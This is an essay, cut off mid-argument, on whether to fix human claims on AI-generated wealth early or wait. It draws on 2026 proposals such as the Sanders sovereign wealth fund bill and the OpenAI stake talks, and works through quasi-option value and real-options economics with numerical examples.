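# Fixing Human Claims on AI Wealth Early or Leaving Them Open: Commitment, Flexibility and the Timing of Irreversible Agreements

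## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

Most people live on what they earn by working, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund largely by taxing people who work. Artificial intelligence could weaken the link between work and income. In an AI-run economy, where AI systems do most of the work and make most of the production decisions, output might be enormous while employers have little reason to pay anyone a wage. Shareholders in the companies running the AI systems would still have an income, but everyone else would need some other claim on what the economy produces.

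A guaranteed human claim on the output or ownership of an AI-run economy is an *entitlement*. It could be company stock that a public fund holds for everyone, or a fixed share of tax revenue that the state pays out in cash. The closest existing models are funds built on oil revenue. Norway set up its fund in 1990, and it now manages well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* Entitlements can differ in how much they guarantee. Alaska has a similar permanent fund that pays residents a yearly dividend, but the amount varies. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from June 2026.

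### Leverage, and why it may shrink

People need *leverage* to obtain a share of an economy. They have it when others need what they supply, or when they can harm others if the parties reach no agreement. One source is labour. Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, so a strike hurts both. Votes are another, since elected legislators can tax AI companies or delay their products. A third is consent to construction. Data centres need land, power and permits, and politicians can refuse all three. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed blocking the development of new AI infrastructure, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美参议员桑德斯* (2026).

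The case that leverage will decline is easiest to make for labour. If AI systems can do the work, a strike costs the employer little. Withholding consent to construction gives people the most leverage while there is still a lot to build, and less once the data centres are running. It is harder to predict whether votes will lose their force. People who produce nothing can still vote, and in principle a majority could tax AI companies at any time. But a government that draws most of its revenue from a few companies has to care what they want, and money already influences elections. Sanders complains, in the same report, that any member of Congress who starts to discuss sensible regulation faces an advertising campaign with "unlimited funds" behind it.

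This claim rests mostly on argument, with little measurement. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that technology companies made up nearly a third of US layoffs in the first half of 2026 while raising their spending on AI, but also notes that forecasts of job displacement are disputed. Layoffs in one industry don't show a general loss of bargaining power, though such a loss is plausible enough to plan for. The *bargaining window* is the period in which people still have enough leverage to obtain an entitlement worth having. Nobody knows when it will close, or whether it has to.

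### Fixing the wrong claim, or waiting too long

People could secure a claim early, then find that they chose badly and cannot get out of it. A step is *irreversible* if it is impossible to undo, or so hard to undo that the difficulty must count in the decision. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a useful warning from Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about equity markets, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. The claim was equal and universal, which is more than most proposals for AI would guarantee, but letting holders sell immediately was enough to make it fail. An AI entitlement could also fail in less dramatic ways. The public might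 own half of companies that rivals then overtake, or hold a right to a fixed sum that growth makes negligible.

The opposite mistake is to wait until good terms are out of reach. This can happen without a dramatic blunder, because each year people can make a respectable case for another year of study, and they may even be right about how little anyone knows. By the time the right claim is obvious to everybody, the owners of the AI systems need nothing from the people asking for it, so what those people receive depends on the owners' generosity.

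Waiting is therefore risky and partly irreversible, even though it looks safe. A legislature that postpones a decision can return to it later but cannot recover the leverage its voters lose in the meantime.

The common view is that people should delay consequential and lasting agreements until they know much more about the world that advanced AI produces and have had time to reflect on their values, since they may otherwise regret what they signed. The opposing view, which Forethought defends for some kinds of deal, is that certain agreements are possible only while neither side knows who will come out ahead. Once the parties find out, the winner has no reason to sign.

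### What was on offer in 2026

This choice stopped being purely theoretical in the United States in 2026. On 18 June Sanders introduced the most ambitious proposal, the Senate bill already mentioned. It would tax companies that receive more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. They would pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of the company. A firm with 100 million shares would thus issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and its existing owners' stake would fall from 100% to 50%. Whenever the firm later issued more shares, including to its own staff, it would owe the Treasury a matching number. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business.

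*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, values the holding at $7 trillion and says that a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people.

The bill has no expiry clause, but Congress could repeal it in any later year. Returning the shares would be harder. Many of the owners who bore the original loss would have sold by then to buyers who paid a price that already reflected it, so giving the shares back would reward the wrong people. Putting divided companies back together would also be expensive.

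The bill doesn't settle what individuals would receive, which is the part people would care about most. Under the U.S. Senate text, Congress may appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, for direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, "in such manner as Congress may provide". No individual acquires a right to $1,000. By the definition above, the bill is a strong guarantee of public ownership but a fairly weak entitlement, because Congress decides each year what people get from the fund.

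Besides providing income, the bill would have a seven-member commission vote the public's shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards, which could preserve some leverage after labour has lost its own. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that government directors with a common agenda, sitting on the boards of rival companies, could lead those companies to coordinate, even though the bill forbids the commission to use its votes that way. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. If either objection is right, the bill could be the same kind of mistake as Russia's.

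Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law soon. Over the summer, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed one sponsor and showed no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged passage unlikely under a Republican Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027, and unpassed bills lapse with it, so as of December 2026 Sanders has a few weeks left before he would have to reintroduce the bill.

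The public seems keener than the Senate. Stanciuc reports that 69% of the 1,690 US adults surveyed by the polling firm Verasight supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Chance error is only two or three points either way. The wording is a bigger worry, and Stanciuc lists it among the objections, since people who like the sound of a public fund may like it less after hearing about property rights or lost investment. A poll binds nobody, so there is nothing to reverse, and opinion can turn within months. The result matters as evidence of leverage, because it suggests that many voters in July 2026 would have supported a very large claim, although their support had not moved the bill out of committee.

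OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, outlined its own version of a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Its paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, describes a fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Sanders quotes that line in the bill as evidence of industry support. The line specifies who should benefit but not how large the stake should be, which is what a company facing a proposed 50% levy would dispute. The paper is only a proposal and commits no one, including OpenAI. If companies did donate shares to such a fund, the donation would be hard to reverse.

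The idea has gone furthest, in a quieter form, in talks with the Trump administration. President Trump ordered officials in 2025 to draft plans for a national wealth fund, and the government has since bought into Intel, US Steel and other companies. In June 2026 Trump spoke of meeting AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to Zuckerman. News outlets reported in early July that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were very preliminary, the aim was for other AI labs to give similar stakes, and the shares might reach households through Trump accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington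 delayed GPT-5.6*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", but he lists none in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

The sums are small. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that private investors value OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so a 5% stake is worth about $42 billion, or $125 per American. Paying out 5% of the stake's value each year would give each person around $6. If every company the Sanders bill covers gave 5% instead of 50%, the yearly payment would be about $100.

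A minority stake is easy to reverse in the direction the public should worry about, because a later administration could sell the shares. Two consequences might be harder to reverse. Politicians who have accepted 5% as the public's portion may find it harder to ask for more. And, as Axios points out, the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The stake could therefore weaken the leverage that produced it. Almost everything else is undecided, including who would receive the money and whether the government would vote its shares. DeHaven adds that no formal federal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one, so a lasting version needs Congress. Nobody had announced terms by late August 2026, and it is unclear whether the talks progressed in the autumn.

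A company might make such an offer because it needs something from the government. Tom's Hardware notes that the offer came days after Washington had delayed one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation and competition. The delay can't be the whole explanation, since Altman reportedly first floated the idea in 2025. But all of these needs give the government leverage, which suggests that it had room to bargain in 2026. They don't show whether 5% was the best offer it could have got or only an opening bid.

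### A running example

To simplify, suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the profits of an AI-run economy stay with a few AI companies, so a claim on their stock is the right one to hold. In the other, competition eliminates most of those profits and the gains go to whoever owns land and energy, so a claim on those would have been better. The right claim for the world that occurs pays 100, in arbitrary units, and the wrong one pays 20.

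People who fix a claim now must guess which world they will be in, and on average they get 60, halfway between 100 for a right guess and 20 for a wrong one. People who wait until they know can choose the right claim and get 100 if they still have leverage, but they get 10 if they have lost it. The chance that they lose it while waiting is *q*. A partial agreement, which might guarantee a minimum now and leave the form of the claim for later talks, gives them 90 if their leverage lasts and 40 if it does not.

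| Choice today | People keep their leverage (chance 1 − *q*) | People lose their leverage (chance *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a claim now | 60 on average | 60 on average |
| Wait until the world is known | 100 | 10 |
| Sign a partial agreement now | 90 | 40 |

The top row is the same in both columns because the example optimistically assumes that the other side honours a signed claim even after people can no longer enforce it.

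The example also assumes that the two worlds are equally likely and that *q* is known. People deciding in 2026 face *deep uncertainty*, which means they do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. They have no record of earlier AI-run economies to estimate from. They can't even agree on what the companies are worth. Sanders's $7 trillion rests on current valuations, while Zuckerman points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth $1 trillion or more when they go public, yet both appear to have struggled to turn a profit.

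## Working out what waiting could teach

The best case for keeping entitlements open comes from the running example, where people average 60 by fixing a claim now and get 100 by choosing once they know which world they are in. A few more years of prices and profits might show them which it is. People who have signed nothing by then can ask for the right claim, but those already holding the wrong one could do little with that information.

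Economists worked out the size of this advantage in the 1970s. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. In the same year, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a tract of wild land that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. They named the value that such planners leave out *quasi-option value*, the gain from being able to use later information, which exists only if the decision is still open. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

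### Two periods, worked backwards

Suppose people can fix a claim in period one or wait until period two, and that between the periods they learn which world they are in. Anyone who fixes a claim in period one can't change it later. Suppose also, for now, that people who wait keep all their leverage.

People who wait until period two can see which world has occurred and pick the claim that fits it, so waiting is worth 100 whichever world it is. If they waited but learned nothing, the best they could do would be to pick the claim with the higher average, and both average 60. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 100 − 60 = 40.

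The general formula has the same two parts. Let *v*(*c*, *w*) be what claim *c* pays in world *w*, let E stand for the average over worlds, and let max stand for choosing the best claim:

Quasi-option value = E[max *v*(*c*, *w*)] − max E[*v*(*c*, *w*)]

People who learn can choose after seeing how the world turns out, so their expected payoff is the average of the best payoffs across possible outcomes. People who don't learn must choose beforehand, so the most they can expect is the average payoff of the best single choice. Payoffs in period one cancel out of the difference, because people wait in both cases. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, therefore calls this difference the value of learning conditional on postponement.

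The gain from learning before choosing can't be negative. People who learn which world they are in can still take the claim they would have chosen without knowing, and the best claim in each world pays at least as much as that one. The result doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk, since every figure so far is a plain average. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the right claim paid 120 and the wrong one nothing, fixing a claim now would still be worth 60, but waiting would be worth 120.

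An option can be worth keeping even when it looks poor on average. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrate this with a wild relative of corn found in Jalisco, Mexico. It grows back every year and resists several major viruses, so breeders might turn it into a cheaper crop, but only if nobody clears its habitat first. Using a real estimate of the US corn market and made-up odds, they put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at under $0.8 billion. Quasi-option value still came to $328 million. A planner should therefore clear the land only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the chance to learn would clear it for any immediate gain. In 2026 most proposals for an entitlement concern company stock. A claim on land or energy may look worse on average,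 as preserving the wild corn did, but the chance to learn more is a reason to keep it available. How strong a reason depends on odds that nobody has estimated for AI.

### Evidence that is only partly right

A more realistic assumption is that people who wait get only a forecast of which world has arrived, and choose the claim it points to. If the forecast is right with probability *a*, they get 100 with probability *a* and 20 otherwise, so waiting is worth 100*a* + 20(1 − *a*), or 20 + 80*a*, on average.

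| Chance *a* that the forecast is right | Waiting is worth | Gain over fixing a claim now at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 0 |
| 75% | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 92 | 32 |
| 100% | 100 | 40 |

If the forecast is right only 50% of the time, it is no better than a coin toss and waiting gains nothing. At 75% accuracy, which would be a very good record for a forecast about the shape of a new economy, half of the original gain remains. Each additional percentage point of accuracy adds 0.8 to the gain.

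Only accuracy about which claim to choose matters here. AI systems do most of the work in both worlds of the example, so people could predict AI's technical progress well and still have no idea whether to ask for stock or land. Evidence on whether AI companies can keep their prices well above their costs once rivals catch up would help, as would evidence on how much of their revenue goes to suppliers of power and sites. The people deciding must also act on what they learn. If a legislature splits along party lines over what the evidence means and then picks a claim for other reasons, its *a* is close to 50% however good the evidence was.

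### An offer that rewards signing early

Suppose the companies add a payment of 5 for people who sign in period one, and that waiting again reveals for certain which world it is. Fixing a claim now is worth 65. Waiting is still worth 100, so the net gain from waiting falls to 35. Quasi-option value remains 40, because it compares waiting with learning to waiting without it, and people who wait miss the payment in both cases. The difference of 5 is the payment lost by waiting, since someone who waited and learned nothing would get 60 later instead of 65 now. If the forecast is imperfect, the payment can change which choice is better. Waiting is worth more than 65 only when *a* is above 56.25%.

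If the companies had offered 45, fixing a claim now would be worth 105 and people should sign, even though quasi-option value would still be 40. Economists have confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, said they disagreed because he had calculated the net benefit of preservation instead, but they agreed that immediate development can be right. Quasi-option value corrects for ignoring what people may learn, and a large enough reward for acting now outweighs it.

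Finance has a measure that gives the net figure directly. A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly and irreversible step later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck value it by comparing the best plan for someone who can act now or later with the best plan for someone who must act now or never. With the payment of 5, the difference is 100 − 65 = 35. With the payment of 45, it is zero, because both people would sign at once. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent. Later work showed that they are not, and Traeger derives the general relation between them. They agree in the original example, where both are 40, because postponing without learning anything loses nothing there.

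A negotiator could also define quasi-option value correctly but misuse it by ignoring the option to sign later. Suppose that there is no early payment and that people who never fix a claim get 10. Fixing a claim now is worth 50 more than never fixing one, and a negotiator who compares that only with the quasi-option value of 40 would wrongly conclude that they should sign. People who decline today can still sign tomorrow, and even if they learn nothing in the meantime, doing so is worth 60 − 10 = 50 more than never signing. Traeger calls this the simple option value. Adding it to the quasi-option value makes waiting worth 40 + 50 = 90 more than never signing, so waiting beats signing now by 40. Advocates of an early deal make the same mistake when they compare a proposed fund with having no fund. The alternative to a bill this year includes a bill in some later year, provided that one is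 still possible.

The running example leaves out impatience, which can reverse the answer even without any loss of leverage. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Going ahead now yields an average profit of 1. An investor who waits one period can skip the project in the bad case, which raises the average profit to 1.5 but delays it. Waiting is better only if the investor values a payoff next period at more than two-thirds of the same payoff today. A pension fund probably would, but a household that has just lost its wages might not, and it would have good reason to prefer a flawed claim that starts paying now.

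### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the derivation, people learn more as time passes, whatever they do. That assumption was reasonable for Arrow and Fisher's problem, because researchers can study whether a plant has medicinal uses without clearing the valley where it grows. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this independent learning, and contrast it with the case of an oil company that can find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling. If people can learn only by acting, waiting teaches them nothing, so the case for some early action is stronger.

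Entitlements involve both sorts of question. Whether profits end up with AI companies or landowners will become clearer with time, and setting up a small public fund would reveal little about it. How people treat a claim once they have it is more like the oil. Russian officials could have studied vouchers for another decade without finding out how quickly poor households would sell them, but they might have learned this within months from a trial in one region. Nobody knows whether government-appointed directors would push rival AI companies into coordinating, but a commission that voted the shares in a small public stake for a few years would give some evidence.

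There is also the question of how much people must do in order to learn. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything, so a tiny trial would be enough and people could keep nearly all of their flexibility. Fisher and Hanemann reply that the right amount depends on how fast the returns to further development diminish, and that a trial of intermediate size may be best. A fund that pays each person $6 a year is unlikely to show how people would behave if the payments were most of their income.

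*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. A pilot beats waiting exactly when it costs less than the amount by which it raises the expected value of the later decision. In the running example, if waiting alone would produce a forecast that is right 75% of the time and a pilot would raise that to 90%, the expected value would rise from 80 to 92, so people should pay up to 12 for the pilot. A pilot that produces good publicity but does not raise *a* is worth nothing.

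In Tewari's example, the best choice depends on how much of AI's later progress an installed system can absorb. When it can absorb only a fifth, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full installation −0.098, in arbitrary units. When it can absorb four-fifths, full installation is the best option, at 0.358. By the same reasoning, a claim that adjusts as the economy changes would be safer to fix early than a claim to stock in a few named companies. The figures are invented, though, and Tewari works for an investment firm that may hold stakes in AI companies. His pilot also differs from an entitlement trial because it makes the firm better at using AI without improving its forecasts. More importantly, the firm in the main model has no competitors. Tewari accounts for the loss from being overtaken by rivals only by subtracting it from the value of waiting or piloting, and notes that it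 makes firms commit earlier.

Gradual development is another way to combine the two kinds of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026), a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. Scaling reveals some benefits and dangers, and the passage of time reveals others. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may also gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how far the company may have scaled by each date and revising the cap as evidence comes in. A company that stays below the cap can still stop if bad news arrives later. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only policy, among those that protect equally well against the worst case, that the regulator would never have reason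 to abandon along the way.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit applies to AI. Limiting how fast the public's claim grows would be a different policy. The public's stake might grow by a few percentage points a year, and stop growing if the evidence turned against company stock. Both policies give people time to learn, but AI would keep advancing at its usual pace under the second. Slowing AI also gives governments time to build institutions, as Koh and Sanguanmoo note. Only the limit on AI protects people's leverage, because it delays the point at which employers stop needing them. This protection depends on the model's assumption that the regulator can enforce the cap at every date.

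The derivation likewise assumes that people who wait can choose any claim in period two that they could have chosen in period one. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that delay can remove the opportunity to act altogether, not just reduce the benefits of acting. If the companies will no longer agree to anything in period two, knowing the right claim is worth very little. The 40 is therefore the most that people in the example can gain by waiting, and they get it only if their right to act later is secure.

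### When better information favours commitment

It seems natural that people who expect to learn more should commit to less. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed this for choices between a step that fixes everything and one that fixes nothing. In such cases, the prospect of better information can only favour keeping options open. He counts one source of information as better than another if every decision-maker would be at least as well off with it. By that standard, a forecast that is right 90% of the time is better than one right 75% of the time, because anyone could turn the first into the second by misreporting some of its answers.

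But most real choices are about how much to commit, and the result is less secure for those. According to Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), some conclusions from the all-or-nothing case need changing once intermediate steps are possible. Epstein had already found examples, including one about a person deciding how much wealth to spend now and how much to save. If that person will soon learn more about investment returns and mainly wants steady consumption, they may spend more today, even though spending is irreversible. Better information will let them invest more wisely, so a smaller sum can support the same standard of living later.

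His other example is a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm that expects good information buys fewer machines and adjusts by hiring. If workers are of little use without machines, the firm may buy more machines, because it couldn't respond to good news without them. Epstein's general condition concerns how the benefit of a slightly larger first step varies with what people later believe. Better information calls for a larger first step if that benefit curves upwards when plotted against beliefs, and a smaller one if it curves downwards. If it does neither, better information can call for either a larger or a smaller first step.

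The example of the firm is more useful for thinking about entitlements. A register of eligible people, a payment system and a public body with legal authority to hold shares all cost money that a government can't fully recover. But a government without them might learn which claim is right and be unable to deliver it for years. So the prospect of learning could be a reason to build them early, while leaving open what the fund should hold.

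Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have read too much into such exceptions. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a case that fails it may still favour flexibility. They also object to defining flexibility as the number of options left open, and ask instead whether better information moves people closer to the choice that gives them the most freedom later. By their definition, some apparent exceptions disappear. They accept that others are real but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, one remaining exception arises when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, as with the saver. Their reply restores the general presumption in favour of flexibility. It doesn't show that doing less today is always the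 flexible choice, and for a government that has no way to pay its citizens, it probably isn't.

### Waiting for better values

People may also be uncertain about what they ought to want. The payoffs of 100 and 20 depend on everyone already agreeing how to score a claim. But even people who know exactly how the AI-run economy works could disagree about whether the public should have income or control, whether a claim should pass to children, and whether it should extend to people in countries with no AI companies. Sanders's bill would pay only people in America. A later generation might regard that as an obvious injustice, after the shares and their voting rights had been national property for decades.

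The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the most ambitious version of this argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He proposes that once humanity has reduced the risk of destroying itself, it should enter a *long reflection*, a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything that settles it. They would need enough confidence in the broad direction before each irreversible step, but they wouldn't have to finish moral philosophy first. William MacAskill, another philosopher who has promoted the idea, wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a full long reflection was unlikely to happen and that people should treat it as an ideal to approximate.

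The formula for quasi-option value also works for moral questions, if *w* stands for which moral view is right. Many past societies were confident but badly wrong about slavery or the status of women, so the gain from reflection could be large. This argument is strongest against permanent arrangements, since an entitlement written to last for centuries would impose the values of people who had thought about AI-run economies for only a few years.

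The value of *a* is much harder to estimate. Profits eventually appear in company accounts, but nothing comparable shows whether people have found the right values, and they may become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even in favourable conditions. They put more hope in compromise between groups with different values. That weakens the case for delay, because a group needs something to offer in a compromise, and the groups that waited longest may have the least to offer.

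Reflection also helps only if those who reflect can still act on their conclusions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave every hard problem to more capable future AI systems, even if those systems would give excellent advice, because some decisions will come before the advice is available. MacAskill's 2022 book describes a related difficulty that he calls the lock-in paradox. A society may have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech and against any single group taking power, to keep its values open to revision. An entitlement to AI wealth could be another such institution, since people who depend on an AI company's goodwill for their income are badly placed to argue about how the company should use its power.

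A defender of the long reflection can accept all this and still object to most of the proposals made in 2026. People can be guaranteed a part in later decisions without anyone deciding now who should own half of each AI company. But the guarantee has to be made before the reflection ends. If someone concludes in 2045 that the public should have held a different claim, that knowledge is useful only if the companies still have a reason to agree to that claim.

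## Counting the risk of losing leverage while waiting

If people in the running example may lose their leverage while they wait, the gain of 40 from learning shrinks and can become a loss. Climate economists have worked on a similar problem since the early 1990s. While a government waits to learn more about global warming, greenhouse gases build up.

### Sunk costs and lasting damage

The argument Arrow, Fisher and Henry made in 1974 seems to imply that governments should cut emissions early. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a government that expects to learn more about the harm should emit less until it does. But cutting emissions is hard to undo too. A power company that fits scrubbers, which remove pollutants from exhaust gas, can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*,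 analysed the tension between emitting less today to avoid lasting damage and investing less in pollution control to avoid paying for equipment the government might regret.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) distinguishes a policy's sunk cost, which is money that can't be recovered once spent, from its sunk benefit, which is the prevention of damage that nobody could reverse later. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility. It makes early action look too attractive by leaving out the chance to save the money, and not attractive enough by leaving out the permanence of the damage. A government could therefore be right to reject a policy that passes the ordinary test, or to adopt one that fails it.

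*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) uses an invented example to show that either effect can be larger. A government can spend $2 billion now to end the emissions of a pollutant, or decide in ten years. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of harm a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the harm will be $10 or $30 a ton from then on, with equal chances. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Acting now would prevent $2.5 billion of harm, so it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test by $500 million. But waiting is better by $87 million, because there is an even chance that the harm will be low and the government can keep its money. If the pollutant decayed by only 1% a year, more of the damage would last, and acting now would be better by $162 million.

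If the later harm could be either zero or $40 a ton, the advantage of waiting would rise from $87 million to $506 million, because the government would regret acting more if the harm turned out to be zero. If instead the government could recover 90% of the $2 billion by cancelling the policy in year ten, acting now would be worth $98 million more than waiting. The case for fixing entitlements early is likewise stronger when people can leave the agreement with little loss.

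Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect will dominate. In an earlier model, which Pindyck summarises, Kolstad showed that faster learning calls for lower emissions today if cutting them involves no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can call for either lower or higher emissions. Epstein identified one condition under which better information calls for a smaller first step and another under which it calls for a larger one, but Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, proved that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither.

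The remaining option is to calculate with specific numbers. When Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty and learning to an existing model of warming, the prospect of better information called for smaller emissions cuts today for most of the values they tried. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, likewise reports that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage, though he reconsiders this for damage that has a tipping point. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find that the decision depends on the type and level of uncertainty.

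Delay is more dangerous for entitlements than in the climate economists' models, so it would be a mistake to carry over their lean towards it. With entitlements, the sunk cost of acting early is a wrong claim that people can't exchange, and lost leverage takes the place of lasting environmental damage. In Pindyck's models, a government that waits can still pass the same law later at the same cost, even though the environment is dirtier by then, but people who lose their leverage may be unable to get any agreement worth having. How much this adds to the danger of delay depends on how likely they are to lose it.

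### The break-even chance of losing leverage

People who wait in the running example get 100 if their leverage lasts, which has probability 1 − *q*, and 10 if it doesn't. On average they get

100(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 100 − 90*q*

Fixing a claim now is worth 60. Waiting adds a quasi-option value of 40, but people lose 90 if the bargaining window closes before they act. If the probability of that is *q*, waiting is worth 100 − 90*q*, which is more than 60 when *q* is below 40/90, or about 44%. Waiting is worth 82 when *q* is 20% and 46 when *q* is 60%.

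In the example, people should wait even if they face a risk of up to 44% of losing their leverage and ending up with very little, because a wrong claim is nearly as bad as losing leverage altogether. If the wrong claim paid 60 instead of 20, fixing one now would be worth 80 and the break-even *q* would fall to 22%. So one way to make early agreement safer is to look for claims that do tolerably well in both worlds, even if they are ideal in neither.

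The same *q* means something different for a wait of two years than for a wait of ten. The *hazard rate* is the yearly rate at which people lose their leverage, given that they still have it. If that rate is a constant λ, they keep their leverage for *T* years with probability e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718, and so

*q* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*)

Setting *q* to 40/90 and solving for λ gives a break-even hazard rate of about 0.588/*T*. If people need five years to find out which world they are in, they should wait only if the hazard rate is below about 12% a year.

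The break-even point is lower still if people learn only imperfectly. With a forecast that is right 75% of the time, those who keep their leverage get 80 on average, and those who lose it get 10. Waiting is worth 80 − 70*q*, so the break-even *q* falls from 44% to 29%. It falls because the less accurate forecast halves the gain from learning but reduces the harm from losing leverage only from 90 to 70.

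| Years spent learning | Break-even hazard rate if people learn for certain | Break-even hazard rate with a forecast that is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% a year | 17% a year |
| 5 | 12% a year | 7% a year |
| 10 | 6% a year | 3% a year |

People may be right to keep waiting even if they were wrong to start. Suppose the hazard rate is 20% a year and certainty is five years away. Waiting is worth 43, so they should fix a claim at 60. If they wait anyway and still have their leverage after three years, waiting the remaining two is worth 70, so they should now continue. They have already survived the risk of the first three years, so only the risk of the next two affects the decision.

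People should not necessarily wait until they are sure, either. Suppose the hazard rate is 6% a year, and they will have a forecast with 75% accuracy after two years but certainty only after ten. Waiting two years and then acting on the forecast is worth 72, compared with 60 for fixing a claim now and 59 for waiting ten years. It is the best of the three plans even though people who follow it will choose the wrong claim a quarter of the time. A legislature that acts only on conclusive evidence would rule it out.

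Leverage may also decline gradually. Suppose the companies will always agree to something, but the best claim they will accept shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. If certainty takes five years, a yearly decline of about 9.7% reduces the right claim from 100 to 60, since 0.903 to the fifth power is about 0.6. If terms worsen faster than that, people should fix a claim now. When the loss is sudden, waiting breaks even at a hazard rate of about 12%, or roughly an 11% chance in any one year. That yearly chance is higher than 9.7% only because people who suddenly lose their leverage still get 10.

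Gradual and sudden losses of leverage call for different behaviour during the wait. When the decline is gradual, people can watch the terms get worse and sign if the first year's fall is 20% instead of the 5% they expected. A sudden loss may come without warning. A plan to act once terms start to get worse would be useless if an AI system took over a large share of the work within months, or if one election removed the legislators who would have supported a claim.

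### When the value of a claim never settles

In the running example, people learn everything on a particular day. But share prices and land values keep moving, so someone can always argue for waiting to see where they go next.

McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out when to make an irreversible investment whose value fluctuates, and Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook made their "real-options" rule standard. Let *V* be the value of the claim people would get by signing today, and *C* the value of what they would give up for it, such as tax breaks or permits to build data centres. The ordinary test is to sign once *V* exceeds *C*, but under the real-options rule people should wait until *V* reaches β/(β − 1) times *C*, where β is a number greater than 1 that depends on the discount rate and on how *V* moves. McDonald and Siegel found that, with reasonable figures, an investor should wait until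 benefits are twice the costs.

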